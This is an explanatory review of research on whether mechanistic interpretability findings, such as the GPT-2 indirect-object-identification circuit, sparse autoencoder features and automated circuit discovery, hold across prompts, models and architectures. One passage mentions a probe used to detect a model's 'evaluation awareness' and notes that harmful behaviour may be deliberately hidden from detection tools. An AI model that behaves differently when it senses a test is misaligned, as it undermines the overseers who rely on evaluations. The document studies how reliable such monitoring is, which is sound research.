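# Do interpretability findings generalise across models, datasets and domains, and can security rely on them?

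## What does it mean for an interpretability finding to generalise?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside neural networks, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers design the training procedure, but they do not write the program it produces. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs are good, and no documentation explains what the weights do. Interpretability researchers record what happens inside the network, change parts of it and try to work out what each part does. Many hope this will help with safety, for example by exposing behaviour that ordinary testing would miss.

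Most interpretability work starts with one model and one narrow set of inputs. A much-studied example is indirect object identification (IOI), a small grammar task in which the model should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Suppose researchers explain how one model does this. Their finding generalises if it stays true when the wording, the kind of text, the model, or the use of the explanation changes.

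### The objects of study

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process the text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. The intermediate numbers that the model computes for a particular input are its activations, and researchers record them as the model runs. Researchers can't tell what the activations mean from the recording alone, and the other objects of study are different ways of interpreting it.

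Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that stand for one concept. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a network with three neurons, whose average activations over many texts about cats might be [0.8, 0, 0.35]. The line from zero to that point is then a candidate "cat direction". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses a stricter definition. It requires that a feature predict the presence of the concept, and that turning the feature up or down change the model's behaviour to match.

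A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that finds candidate features without being given a list of concepts. It converts an activation vector h into a long list z of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds h as a sum of the corresponding directions. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ĥ is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the total strength of the features, and λ sets the balance. The list is usually several times longer than h, on the hypothesis (superposition) that networks store more features than they have dimensions. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a label, such as "a name that has already appeared". They claim that the label describes what the feature stands for and, more ambitiously, that the full set of features is a fair inventory of what the model represents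 at that point.

A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given task. The components can be whole attention heads and MLPs, or features from an SAE. Researchers find circuits mainly through interventions, in which they overwrite one component's activations and measure how much the output changes. The resulting claim is about mechanism, meaning which components perform the task and in what order.

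A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train on activations to detect a property. On IOI prompts, they could label each name by whether it has occurred before and train a probe to predict the label. High accuracy on fresh examples shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues want researchers to intervene on the activations before claiming that it does. A probe also depends on its training examples. As Astral Codex Ten points out, a model might represent cats as pets, cats in biology and cats as metaphor along different directions, and a probe trained on one kind of text could miss the others.

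A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour. Researchers often compute it by averaging the activations on prompts that show a behaviour and subtracting the average on prompts that do not. Barez and colleagues describe how Arditi and colleagues (2024) searched through layers and token positions for the difference that best pushed a model towards or away from refusing requests. A successful search shows that the direction influences refusal, but the model may also represent refusal in other ways that the search did not find.

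### The IOI circuit and its tests

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes IOI sentences. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the model's score (logit) for the correct name, such as "Mary", minus its score for the other name, such as "John". Across 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher 99.3 per cent of the time. This comparison ignores every other word the model might produce. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which used its own prompts and scoring, reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent for the same model.

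The central claim was that 26 attention heads do most of the computation by finding the names, dropping any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. "Duplicate token" heads act at the second "John" and pass on the position of the first. "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where they turn the attention of the "name mover" heads away from "John". The name movers then copy the name they attend to, now "Mary", into the output.

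Wang and colleagues used patching to find how the heads were connected. They ran the model on an IOI prompt and again on a version with three unrelated names, which has no correct answer. They took one head's activations from the second run and inserted them into the first, but only along the direct routes from that head to a chosen target. If the logit difference then fell sharply, those routes had been carrying information that the task needs. They started with routes to the output, which revealed three name movers, then looked for the heads that influence the name movers, and continued backwards in this way. They checked the labels separately. When they simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

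The researchers used ablation to test the circuit as a whole. They replaced the activations of the attention heads outside the circuit with average values and left the MLPs alone. They took the averages from the three-name prompts. Averages over ordinary IOI prompts would still carry information that a name is repeated, which is part of what the circuit is supposed to detect. After this ablation, the average logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the performance.

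That percentage is a measure of faithfulness, how much of the full model's behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. A more general version subtracts whatever the model scores with no circuit at all:

f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

Here m is a measure of performance such as the average logit difference, and m(empty) is its value when researchers ablate every component under study. Suppose the full model scores 4.0, the circuit 3.1 and the empty circuit 1.0. Then f = (3.1 − 1.0) / (4.0 − 1.0) = 2.1 / 3.0 = 0.7. Dividing 3.1 by 4.0 would give 0.78, which is higher because it includes the 1.0 that remains without the circuit. The two methods give the same result when the empty circuit scores zero.

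Barez and colleagues note that scores of this form can go above 1 or below 0, and become erratic when the denominator is close to zero. A score can exceed 1 because some heads in GPT-2 Small make the right answer less likely, so a circuit without them can outscore the full model. Averaging can also hide errors on individual prompts. If the full model scores 4 on each of two prompts, the circuit scores 7 on one and 1 on the other, and the empty circuit scores 0 on both, then f is a perfect 1 although the circuit matches the model on neither prompt.

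High faithfulness also doesn't single out one circuit. Wang and colleagues built a cruder circuit with fewer heads, and its average logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the detailed circuit's. They also ablated all the name movers at once and lost only 5 per cent of the logit difference, because "backup" heads took over the copying. They therefore added a test of completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to perform similarly after the same heads are removed from both. This test showed that the explanation was partial even on the prompts it came from. Random removals gave small gaps, but a deliberate search found sets of heads for which the gap reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference.

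### Extending a finding

The smallest extension is to other prompts for the same task. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the prompt. Both names now occur twice, so the three-step procedure deletes both and has no name left to output. The model did get worse, ranking "John" above "Mary" 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent, while the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4 per cent, which suggests that the second "Mary" caused the errors, not the extra length.

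The circuit analysis led Wang and colleagues to a weakness in the model, which is some evidence that duplicate detection matters as they thought. But in cases where the procedure gives no answer, the model still ranked "Mary" first more than three-quarters of the time, so the explanation doesn't cover all of the behaviour. The researchers observed that the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well, a pattern outside their original analysis.

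A finding generalises further if it also holds on other datasets and domains, where the task itself may change. Some descriptions of individual heads passed this test. For example, the duplicate token heads also attended to earlier occurrences of a token in random, meaningless sequences. But a head's known ability may not explain its role in a new task. Earlier researchers had described induction heads as a mechanism for continuing repeated sequences, so that after "A B … A" they help to predict "B". The induction heads in the IOI circuit can do this too, but the circuit uses their output as a pointer to the first "John", so the earlier description would be wrong about what they contribute to this task.

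Researchers can also keep the prompts and change the model. The smallest change is a new seed, the random starting point of training, with everything else the same. Larger changes are a different model size within the same family, or a different family with its own design and training data. For IOI, Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium, the next size up. A small set of heads again directly influenced the output, but some of them attended to neither name. Success on other prompts in GPT-2 Small would not have predicted this. A circuit could explain every phrasing of IOI in GPT-2 Small and still be missing from GPT-2 Medium. It could also appear in every model on the 15 templates but fail in all of them once "Mary" occurs twice.

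In a deployed system, the model is far larger than in a study, nobody has selected the inputs, and the output runs to many words. Most circuit methods, according to Barez and colleagues, explain the choice of a single token. Security use means relying on a method to detect or rule out harmful behaviour, which someone may be trying to hide. Developers nonetheless apply some of these tools to their most advanced models. Astral Codex Ten describes a probe that Anthropic used on its model Claude Mythos to detect "evaluation awareness", meaning signs in the activations that the model registers its situation as a test. A failure to generalise is much harder to notice here than in the IOI task, because an IOI prompt has a known right answer, while nothing in the prompt settles whether the probe's reading is correct.

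### Findings and methods

The claim that path patching works on other models is different from the claim that those models contain the IOI circuit, though the two are easily confused. On GPT-2 Medium, path patching ran without difficulty and identified influential heads, but the description of those heads as name movers carried over only in part.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, has a cleaner example, because he made the same measurement on many very similar models. He used nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of English-language models. For every attention head, he calculated how much attention each token gives, on average, to the token immediately before it. This procedure worked on every model. Heads that attend strongly to the previous token emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps (about two billion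 tokens of text) in models of every size, but their position in the network varied a good deal more than their timing. Trott stresses that the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the first head of layer 3 to have the same job in two training runs.

Whether a finding generalises depends on how one states it. Trott separates a component's function from its position, its timing in training, its relations to other components and its geometry. The claim "head 9 of layer 9 copies names" is unlikely to hold in a model trained from a new seed. "Some heads near the output copy names" is more likely to hold, but a researcher with only that claim would still have to find the heads in each new model.

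With SAEs, the problem can arise within a single model. Astral Codex Ten recounts that different teams mapping the features of the same model reported different results. Barez and colleagues recommend training the SAE several times on the same model, with a different SAE seed each time, and measuring how well the resulting lists of features match. An SAE can reconstruct the activations well on every run and still produce a different list each time, so a reproducible reconstruction score doesn't show that the features are reproducible.

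Conversely, a mechanism may exist in a very large model where searching for it would take too much compute, since path patching requires a separate intervention for each of a huge number of routes. Failure to find a circuit there would be weak evidence that it is absent.

Different uses require different kinds of generalisation. A developer who repeats the analysis on each new model needs the method to generalise, and needs a way to check the result on each model. Someone who takes a head, feature or direction from a published study and relies on it in a different model needs the finding itself to hold there. The method's success on other models is little evidence that the finding holds in this one.

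## Does a circuit found on one set of prompts hold for the rest of the task?

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand, over many rounds of patching. Researchers have since written programs that can score every connection in a model and return a circuit for a new task. Such a circuit describes the prompts used in the search. Whether it also holds for the rest of the task depends on how the program combines those prompts and how differently the model processes them.

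### From a dataset to one circuit

Automated methods treat the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and an edge connects two nodes if the later one can take the earlier one's output as input. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges and Llama-3.1-8B has roughly a million. The researcher writes a few hundred prompts for the task and pairs each with a corrupted version that lacks the information needed for the answer. In an IOI prompt, for example, a new name can replace the second "John". For every prompt, the method scores each edge by estimating how much the output would change if that edge carried its activation from the corrupted run.

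Measuring this directly takes a separate run of the model for every edge, so most researchers approximate it. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by a gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs, because the gradient at a single point can give a poor estimate.

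The method then averages each edge's score over all the prompts, ranks the edges, and keeps the fewest top-ranked edges needed to reach a target faithfulness on fresh prompts, usually 80 per cent or more. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that this procedure returns one circuit whatever the data contain. Suppose a model solves half the prompts through edge A and the other half through edge B. Each edge scores 1 on its own half and 0 on the other, so each averages 0.5, the same as an edge that scores 0.5 on every prompt. An edge essential on only 5 per cent of the prompts averages 0.05 and will probably drop out of the circuit.

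Rai and colleagues deliberately mixed tasks to test whether the faithfulness score would reveal such a mixture. One pair was addition ("10 + 50 =") and entity binding, in which the prompt lists the object in each box and the model has to name the one in a given box. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and limited every circuit to 5 per cent of the model's edges. The addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A circuit from an equal mixture of the two datasets scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Of its edges, 28 per cent were in both single-task circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2 per cent in neither. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores would have no reason to suspect that it combined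 two procedures.

The same thing happened with EAP-IG in all ten combinations of model and task pair tested, and with plain EAP in seven of nine. One of the exceptions was addition with entity binding, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. So averaging can merge two mechanisms in a way the faithfulness score doesn't detect, but it doesn't always do so.

### Variants of one task

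Prompts with the same task label may need different circuits, which is a more realistic worry than mixing different tasks by accident. Rai and colleagues therefore wrote 32 variants of four tasks: 7 of IOI, 17 of entity binding, 5 of addition and 3 of sequence completion, in which a list of names repeats and the model continues it. The variants changed the prompt's complexity (three people instead of two), syntax (passive instead of active) or domain ("Person X" instead of a name). For each variant, they found a circuit on 600 prompts and kept 200 others for testing.

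They then compared variants that differed in one respect, using GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wherever the model was accurate enough at the task. This gave 136 pairs. For each pair, they tested one variant's circuit on the other variant's prompts and compared its faithfulness with that of the other variant's own circuit. They counted a failure when the first circuit was less faithful by more than the choice of test prompts would explain.

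| Task | Pairs | Transfer in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. But three-quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task.

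The worst failure came from eight-box prompts that differed only in which box they asked about. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for the first box had a faithfulness of 0.27 on prompts about the eighth, while the eighth box's own circuit scored 0.93. (The paper's main text describes this as a fall from 0.93 to 0.27 for the first-box circuit, but the detailed results give that circuit 0.80 on its own prompts.) In the other direction, the eighth-box circuit scored 1.22 on first-box prompts. The test counts only shortfalls as failures, so it classed this pair as a one-way transfer, although a circuit that scores 1.22 doesn't match the full model either.

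Rai and colleagues make their strongest claim, that the model may use distinct mechanisms, only about the seven pairs that failed in both directions. Three of these pairs involve the same change, from names to "Person X" and "Person Y" in IOI, which failed in all three models. In GPT-2 Small, the names circuit scored 0.56 on the letter prompts, where the letter circuit scored 0.83. The letter circuit scored 0.60 on the name prompts, where the names circuit scored 0.73. Some of the other failures are narrow. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for the eighth box scored 0.92 on prompts about the fourth, only 0.06 below the fourth box's own circuit and barely outside the margin for noise. Rai and colleagues calculated that margin by resampling the test prompts while keeping each circuit fixed, so it doesn't account for the chance that a second discovery run on the same variant would have given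 a different circuit.

They also compared the circuits' structure using Jaccard similarity, the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 60 have a similarity of 60/140, or 0.43. The median was lower for pairs that failed in both directions (0.45), but it was about the same for pairs that transferred one way (0.55) and both ways (0.54), so it did not distinguish between those two groups. Circuits from two halves of the same variant's data reached only 0.58, so 0.54 is close to the highest similarity to expect.

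To fix this, they propose clustering prompts with similar edge scores before averaging, then finding a circuit for each cluster. This separated different tasks cleanly. Of the seven pairs that failed in both directions, four produced circuits that each covered a different variant, and a fifth showed a weaker version of this pattern. Random groupings showed a boundary in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping, so researchers can't yet rely on it to find differences they don't already know about.

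### A circuit that outperforms its model

A score above 1 can be an artefact of the test. Wang and colleagues had tested the full model, but not the circuit, on prompts in which an extra sentence repeats "Mary" and their three-step procedure fails. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran the circuit on 200 such prompts, and on 200 more in which "Mary" occurs three times (*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024).

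The full model's logit difference fell from 3.48 on ordinary prompts to 2.12 with two Marys and 1.23 with three. The circuit's logit difference hardly fell, at 3.12, 2.72 and 3.17. Faithfulness, which is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, was 0.90, 1.29 and 2.59. Relative to the model, the circuit did best on the prompts where it should fail according to the published explanation.

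Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. Ordinary IOI prompts repeat only "John", so the published circuit has a route to the duplicate token heads only from the second "John". On the new prompts, the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with averages, which removed the signal from the second "Mary". The later heads then received a duplicate signal for "John" but not for "Mary", so the circuit predicted "Mary" almost every time. In the full model, both signals reach the later heads, and one of the S-inhibition heads attends about equally to the two names.

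They then repeated the path patching on the new prompts to find out what the full model does. The resulting circuits contained the same 26 heads as the original. The original had 110 connections, and the new circuits added 10 for the second "Mary" and another 10 for the third. With these additions, the circuits kept between 76 and 80 per cent of the model's logit difference. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is fair for the heads, most of which also kept their roles. But the original connections misrepresent how the model handles the new prompts, and a procedure that deletes every repeated name doesn't explain its behaviour either. How the model chooses between two duplicated names is only partly known. The model does better when "Mary" comes first, and Nainani and colleagues linked this to an early head that attends mainly to whichever name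 appeared first.

Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust*, had already argued that faithfulness scores depend on the ablation. A researcher can replace the missing activations with zeros, with averages, or with activations from a corrupted prompt, and each choice tests the circuit under different conditions. The IOI result shows that a choice that works well on the original prompts can remove relevant information on new ones. Wang and colleagues used averages that carry no information about a duplicate. When the model also relies on a second duplicate, those averages remove information it needs for the task.

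### Different circuits for the same computation

The failures of transfer in entity binding suggest that a model may process different prompts in different ways, but a difference in circuit structure alone is much weaker evidence of this. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a string of unrelated words appears, other words follow, and the string begins again. The model has to supply the next word. They drew the words from four bands according to how often each word occurs in the models' training data, matched the bands for word length, and added a control condition drawn from all four. They ran circuit discovery three times per condition, with fresh words each time, on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

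Their discovery method, ACDC, starts with the whole graph and tries removing one edge at a time. It runs the model with corrupted activations on that edge and on all those already discarded, and discards the edge if the model's output distribution stays within a set distance of the original.

In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, circuits from different frequency bands had a Jaccard similarity of 0.37, while circuits from separate runs on the same band had a similarity of only 0.39. A researcher who had run discovery once per band could have mistaken this variation between runs for evidence that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms. Across the five models, same-band similarity exceeded different-band similarity by 0.013 to 0.032. The difference was statistically reliable, so word frequency did affect which edges ACDC kept, but most of the variation came from repeating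 the search.

The differing circuits did the same job. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on data from another run in the same band, its accuracy stayed within 2 per cent of the original, even in the largest model, where only about a quarter of the edges recurred in all three runs. They then added the edges found in just one condition to those common to all five. These extra edges improved accuracy on the other conditions by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on their own, so they were not mainly handling something specific to that condition, such as rare words. The edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the full circuit's accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters.

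Finding no difference between circuits is informative only if the test could have detected one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on a task with two rules. The first token told the model either to copy from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, direct ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recalling the table depended on MLPs. The discovery procedure detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the two rules had a similarity of 0.21, against 0.79 for repeated runs on one rule, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The contrast between these rules is probably much sharper than the contrast between two ways of copying in a large model, but the result rules out the simplest explanation for finding no difference, which is that the tests never find one.

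The dependence on ablation method that Miller and colleagues described is very large in these data. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, adding the condition-specific edges raised accuracy on their own condition by 0.756 when edges outside the circuit carried corrupted activations, by 0.141 when they carried averages, and by 0.004 when they carried zeros. The added edges helped their own condition slightly more than others, but this difference was significant only with corrupted activations, and Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the ablation produced it. The evidence for that conclusion is thin in the three largest models, because zero ablation leaves their circuits too close to chance to show much of an advantage.

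### Why the two sets of results differ

Both groups compared circuits edge by edge and tested them on other data, so the level of comparison is not the main reason. The level does matter for studies that test whole components, keeping every outgoing connection from any head or MLP with at least one edge in the circuit. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with the edges common to all five conditions, the largest model's accuracy was 0.85 higher than when they kept only those edges. Restoring so much of the model could make almost any two circuits look interchangeable.

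Different scoring may explain some of the gap. Rai and colleagues measured how much of the logit difference a circuit kept, while Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how often the right word came first. If a circuit cuts the right answer's lead from 4 to 1, it keeps only a quarter of the logit difference, but the right answer still comes first. Transfer will therefore tend to look better on the second measure.

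The inputs almost certainly affect how well a circuit transfers. Changing how common the words are doesn't change the steps of a copying task, but asking about the eighth box instead of the first might. With the same model, task and discovery method, circuits transferred less well between boxes that were further apart. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, circuits for neighbouring boxes had similarities of 0.60 to 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the first and eighth boxes.

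The results are consistent with the choice of task mattering too. Sequence completion is the closest of Rai and colleagues' tasks to copying, and all nine of its pairs transferred in both directions, so the two studies agree where they overlap. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose copying because it isolates one narrow behaviour. They repeated the core tests on subject–verb agreement, where the model chooses "is" or "are", and again found broad transfer, but they still varied only word frequency. They also changed the copying prompts in two ways. In the 160-million-parameter model, circuits found with and without the words between the two strings still transferred well to each other's prompts. When the answer came before the string instead of after it, the model got none of the prompts right, so there was no circuit to compare. Neither group varied word frequency in an entity-binding task, so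 the effects of task and input have not been fully separated.

One-way transfer is weak evidence that a model uses separate mechanisms for two sets of prompts. In the largest Pythia model, circuits found on common words reached 72 per cent accuracy on rarer ones, while circuits found on rarer words reached 92 per cent on common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. Rai and colleagues held circuit size constant, so size can't explain their 86 one-way pairs, but separate mechanisms are only one other possible explanation. The evidence for separate mechanisms is strongest for the change from names to letters, where transfer failed in both directions in three models. For someone who wants to apply a published circuit to new prompts, how often transfer fails matters more than why. In Rai and colleagues' tests, it failed in at least one direction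 in 93 of 136 pairs.

### Consistency and specificity

A circuit that holds across a whole task may still tell us little about that task if the same components appear in the circuits for every task. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 Medium's circuit for IOI shared about 78 per cent of its attention heads with its circuit for a question about the colours of objects. They took this as evidence that the model reuses one algorithm for both tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) object that this overlap is hard to interpret without knowing how much the circuits for unrelated tasks overlap.

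They made that comparison on six tasks (IOI, addition, Boolean logic, a multiple-choice question about colours, and the easy and hard halves of a school science test) in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each task, they found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, made up of the top-scoring 10 per cent of components, and defined the task's circuit as the components that occurred in at least half of these. They measured consistency as the share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. They measured specificity as the accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit, minus the average it loses when they ablate the circuits of the other five tasks. If addition lost 60 points when they ablated its own circuit and an average of 58 when they ablated the others, the gap would be 2 points and the circuit would be hardly specific to addition.

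When Li and Subramani used attention heads and whole MLPs as the units, consistency was high but specificity was close to zero. Under EAP-IG, the median overlap between a prompt's circuit and its task's circuit was 88.6 per cent, but the average specificity gap was 0.7 percentage points. When they used individual MLP neurons instead, the gap rose to 29.4 points, but the median overlap within a task fell to 3.9 per cent. They also tried sparse autoencoder features in one of the models, Gemma-2-2B, and these behaved much like neurons.

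High consistency at the component level is weak evidence that a model processes every prompt in the same way, because two prompts can use the same MLP block but few of the same neurons within it. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole MLP blocks, each containing thousands of neurons. The mechanisms that Rai and colleagues suspect in entity binding could use different neurons in the same blocks and still produce nearly identical lists of components.

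The objection to Merullo and colleagues is weaker than the overlap figures suggest, because they counted attention heads and only three of the 17 shared components in Llama-3.2-3B were heads. IOI and the colour task may well share an algorithm. Some component-level circuits are also exceptions to the general pattern, because they do contain a part specific to their task. Ablating the components in the addition circuit that were not in another task's circuit removed 95 per cent of accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks.

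The choice of discovery method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. Li and Subramani also ran relevance patching, which replaces the gradient in EAP-IG with a different way of tracing the output back through the layers. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average component-level Jaccard similarity of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had a similarity of 0.56.

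## Do different models use the same circuits?

Researchers can compare two circuits from the same model by counting the edges they share, but different models have no common list of edges. Heads can't be matched by number either, because the numbering is arbitrary. A model adds up the outputs of the heads in a layer, so swapping two heads along with their weights would leave every model output unchanged. Whether two models use the same circuit therefore depends on how researchers define "the same".

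### Five kinds of match

Trott distinguishes five aspects of a component on which circuits in two models can match, and he uses induction heads as an example. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. A previous-token head in an early layer records at "Potter" that the preceding word was "Harry". At the second "Harry", an induction head in a later layer finds the position with that record and raises the score of "Potter" as the next word.

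Two models match functionally if both contain induction heads, wherever those heads are. They match developmentally if the heads appear at a similar point in training, and positionally if the heads are at a similar depth, either in the same layer or the same fraction of the way through the network. They match relationally if the induction heads in both models use the output of a previous-token head. They match configurationally if the heads are geometrically similar, for example if their weights lie in the same region of weight space.

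Induction heads match well across models on the first four axes. The earlier studies that Trott reviews found them in models of various sizes, emerging at similar points in training and at similar relative depths. The relational match is weaker evidence, because an induction circuit by definition includes a link to a previous-token head. Trott treats a functional match as the minimum for calling two circuits the same, and matches on the other axes as further evidence.

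He also gives a reason to expect induction heads to recur. They find earlier repetitions of tokens, the units the model works with, and this directly helps to predict the next token, which is what the model is trained to do. A circuit for a task that researchers invented, such as IOI, presumably helps less with that prediction.

### Timing and position in Pythia

Trott's own experiment covered the timing and position of previous-token heads, the simpler half of the induction circuit. He ran ten English stories through 36 Pythia models, nine seeds at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), at 16 points in training. For each model at each point, he took the head that attended most strongly to the previous token. He fitted one curve to all 36 models, using only the training step as input. The curve accounted for 95 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.95) and put the onset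 between steps 512 and 2,000. Within that range, Pythia's developers saved copies of the models only at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, so the onset can't be dated more precisely.

Model size made a small difference. In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier, developed faster and reached a higher peak. The average correlation between trajectories was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for two models of different sizes. The heads' position varied even between seeds of the same size. In the 14-million-parameter model, they tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4.

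An R² of 0.95 is easier to reach here than it sounds. The curve follows only the strongest head in each model, so a model with one previous-token head could produce the same curve as a model with ten. Much of the variation is probably the difference between before and after the onset, which any curve that rises at the right time would capture. Trott also points out that he measured only where the heads attend. He did not ablate them, so he could not tell whether the model's predictions depend on them.

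### The same tasks at different sizes

A year earlier, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) published causal evidence from the same family in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They used EAP-IG, with the usual faithfulness target of 80 per cent, to find circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at 154 points in training. The four tasks were IOI, choosing a pronoun to fit a name, choosing a verb to agree with its subject, and "greater-than", in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They then used path patching to check that the types of head known from earlier work on IOI and greater-than did the same jobs in Pythia.

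Above a minimum size, models learned each task after a similar amount of training text. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after two billion tokens. Name mover heads appeared between two and eight billion tokens, during or just before the model became able to do indirect object identification (IOI). Path patching had already shown that these heads contribute to the answer, which the timing alone would only weakly suggest.

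The list of heads was less stable than the timing. A head that did a job at one point in training might later do it weakly or not at all, even while the model's performance held up, so a list of heads can go out of date within a single training run. Tigges and colleagues report that the overall algorithm for IOI persisted through such changes and tended to be similar in models of very different sizes, although larger models needed more components. The study covered only pretraining, not the fine-tuning that turns a language model into a product, so it does not show how much of a circuit survives fine-tuning.

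On IOI, the same type of head can also have opposite effects in different model families. Copy suppression heads lower the score of an earlier word that the model is otherwise likely to repeat. In GPT-2 Small, they lower the score of the correct name, which makes the answer worse, but Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia they lower the score of the incorrect name, which helps. The heads have the same function in both families, but the conclusion that they harm performance on IOI does not carry over from GPT-2 Small to Pythia.

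### Other families and architectures

Models within a family usually share most of their training data and design, so their circuits are the most likely to match. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, a 2026 workshop paper, compared models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters from several families on a task that requires comparing two numbers. The Qwen models had very similar circuits, in which a few attention heads wrote the signal needed for the task. In other families, the information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components. All of the models could do the task, so correct answers did not imply a common mechanism.

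Comparing model families doesn't isolate the cause, because families differ in architecture, training data and often in how they split numbers into tokens. Tokenization alone might change where in the network a model compares numbers.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found a similar split in three models of about a billion parameters with different architectures. Its title refers to a gap in Trott's evidence: a head can have a distinctive attention pattern without the task depending on it. The circuits for tasks that combine several steps differed from model to model. The basic ingredients were more uniform. A companion study by Xu (2026) found that induction and previous-token circuits formed in all three models within the first 0.3 to 2 per cent of training. The onset in Pythia, at about 2 billion of 300 billion tokens (0.7 per cent), falls in the same range. *Pattern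 Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* suggests that if the same differences persist in models with 70 billion parameters or more, a circuit from Llama 3 70B would not transfer to Claude or GPT-4. This extrapolates across a seventyfold difference in size, and nobody has tested it directly.

The paper also raises the possibility that models of the same type share some patterns in their circuits. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model (one that sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs), circuits for the combined tasks relied heavily on previous-token heads. If other mixture-of-experts models do too, researchers could look for those heads first, even if they can't reuse the circuit itself.

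Removing attention is a larger change of architecture. Mamba, a language model, reads text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size, whereas a transformer looks back at every earlier token. Mamba has no attention heads to match with a transformer's. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, compared the two using sparse autoencoders and found that most features had a similar counterpart in the other model. They also found that Mamba's circuit for continuing repeated sequences is structured like the transformer's induction circuit. One difference is that Mamba writes information about a token into its summary one position late, when it processes the next token.

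The result is good evidence that the induction procedure doesn't depend on attention, but weaker evidence about circuits in general, because induction is the mechanism most likely to recur. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports a similarity between Mamba and transformer circuits of 0.78 for activations but only 0.23 for function. Such scores depend on the measure, so they don't contradict Wang, Ge and colleagues. But they are a reason not to infer a shared circuit from similar activations, since two models can hold similar information and use it differently.

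Some of the apparent difference between model families could also come from the circuit search, since Bayat Makou and colleagues got different edges just by repeating the search on one model.

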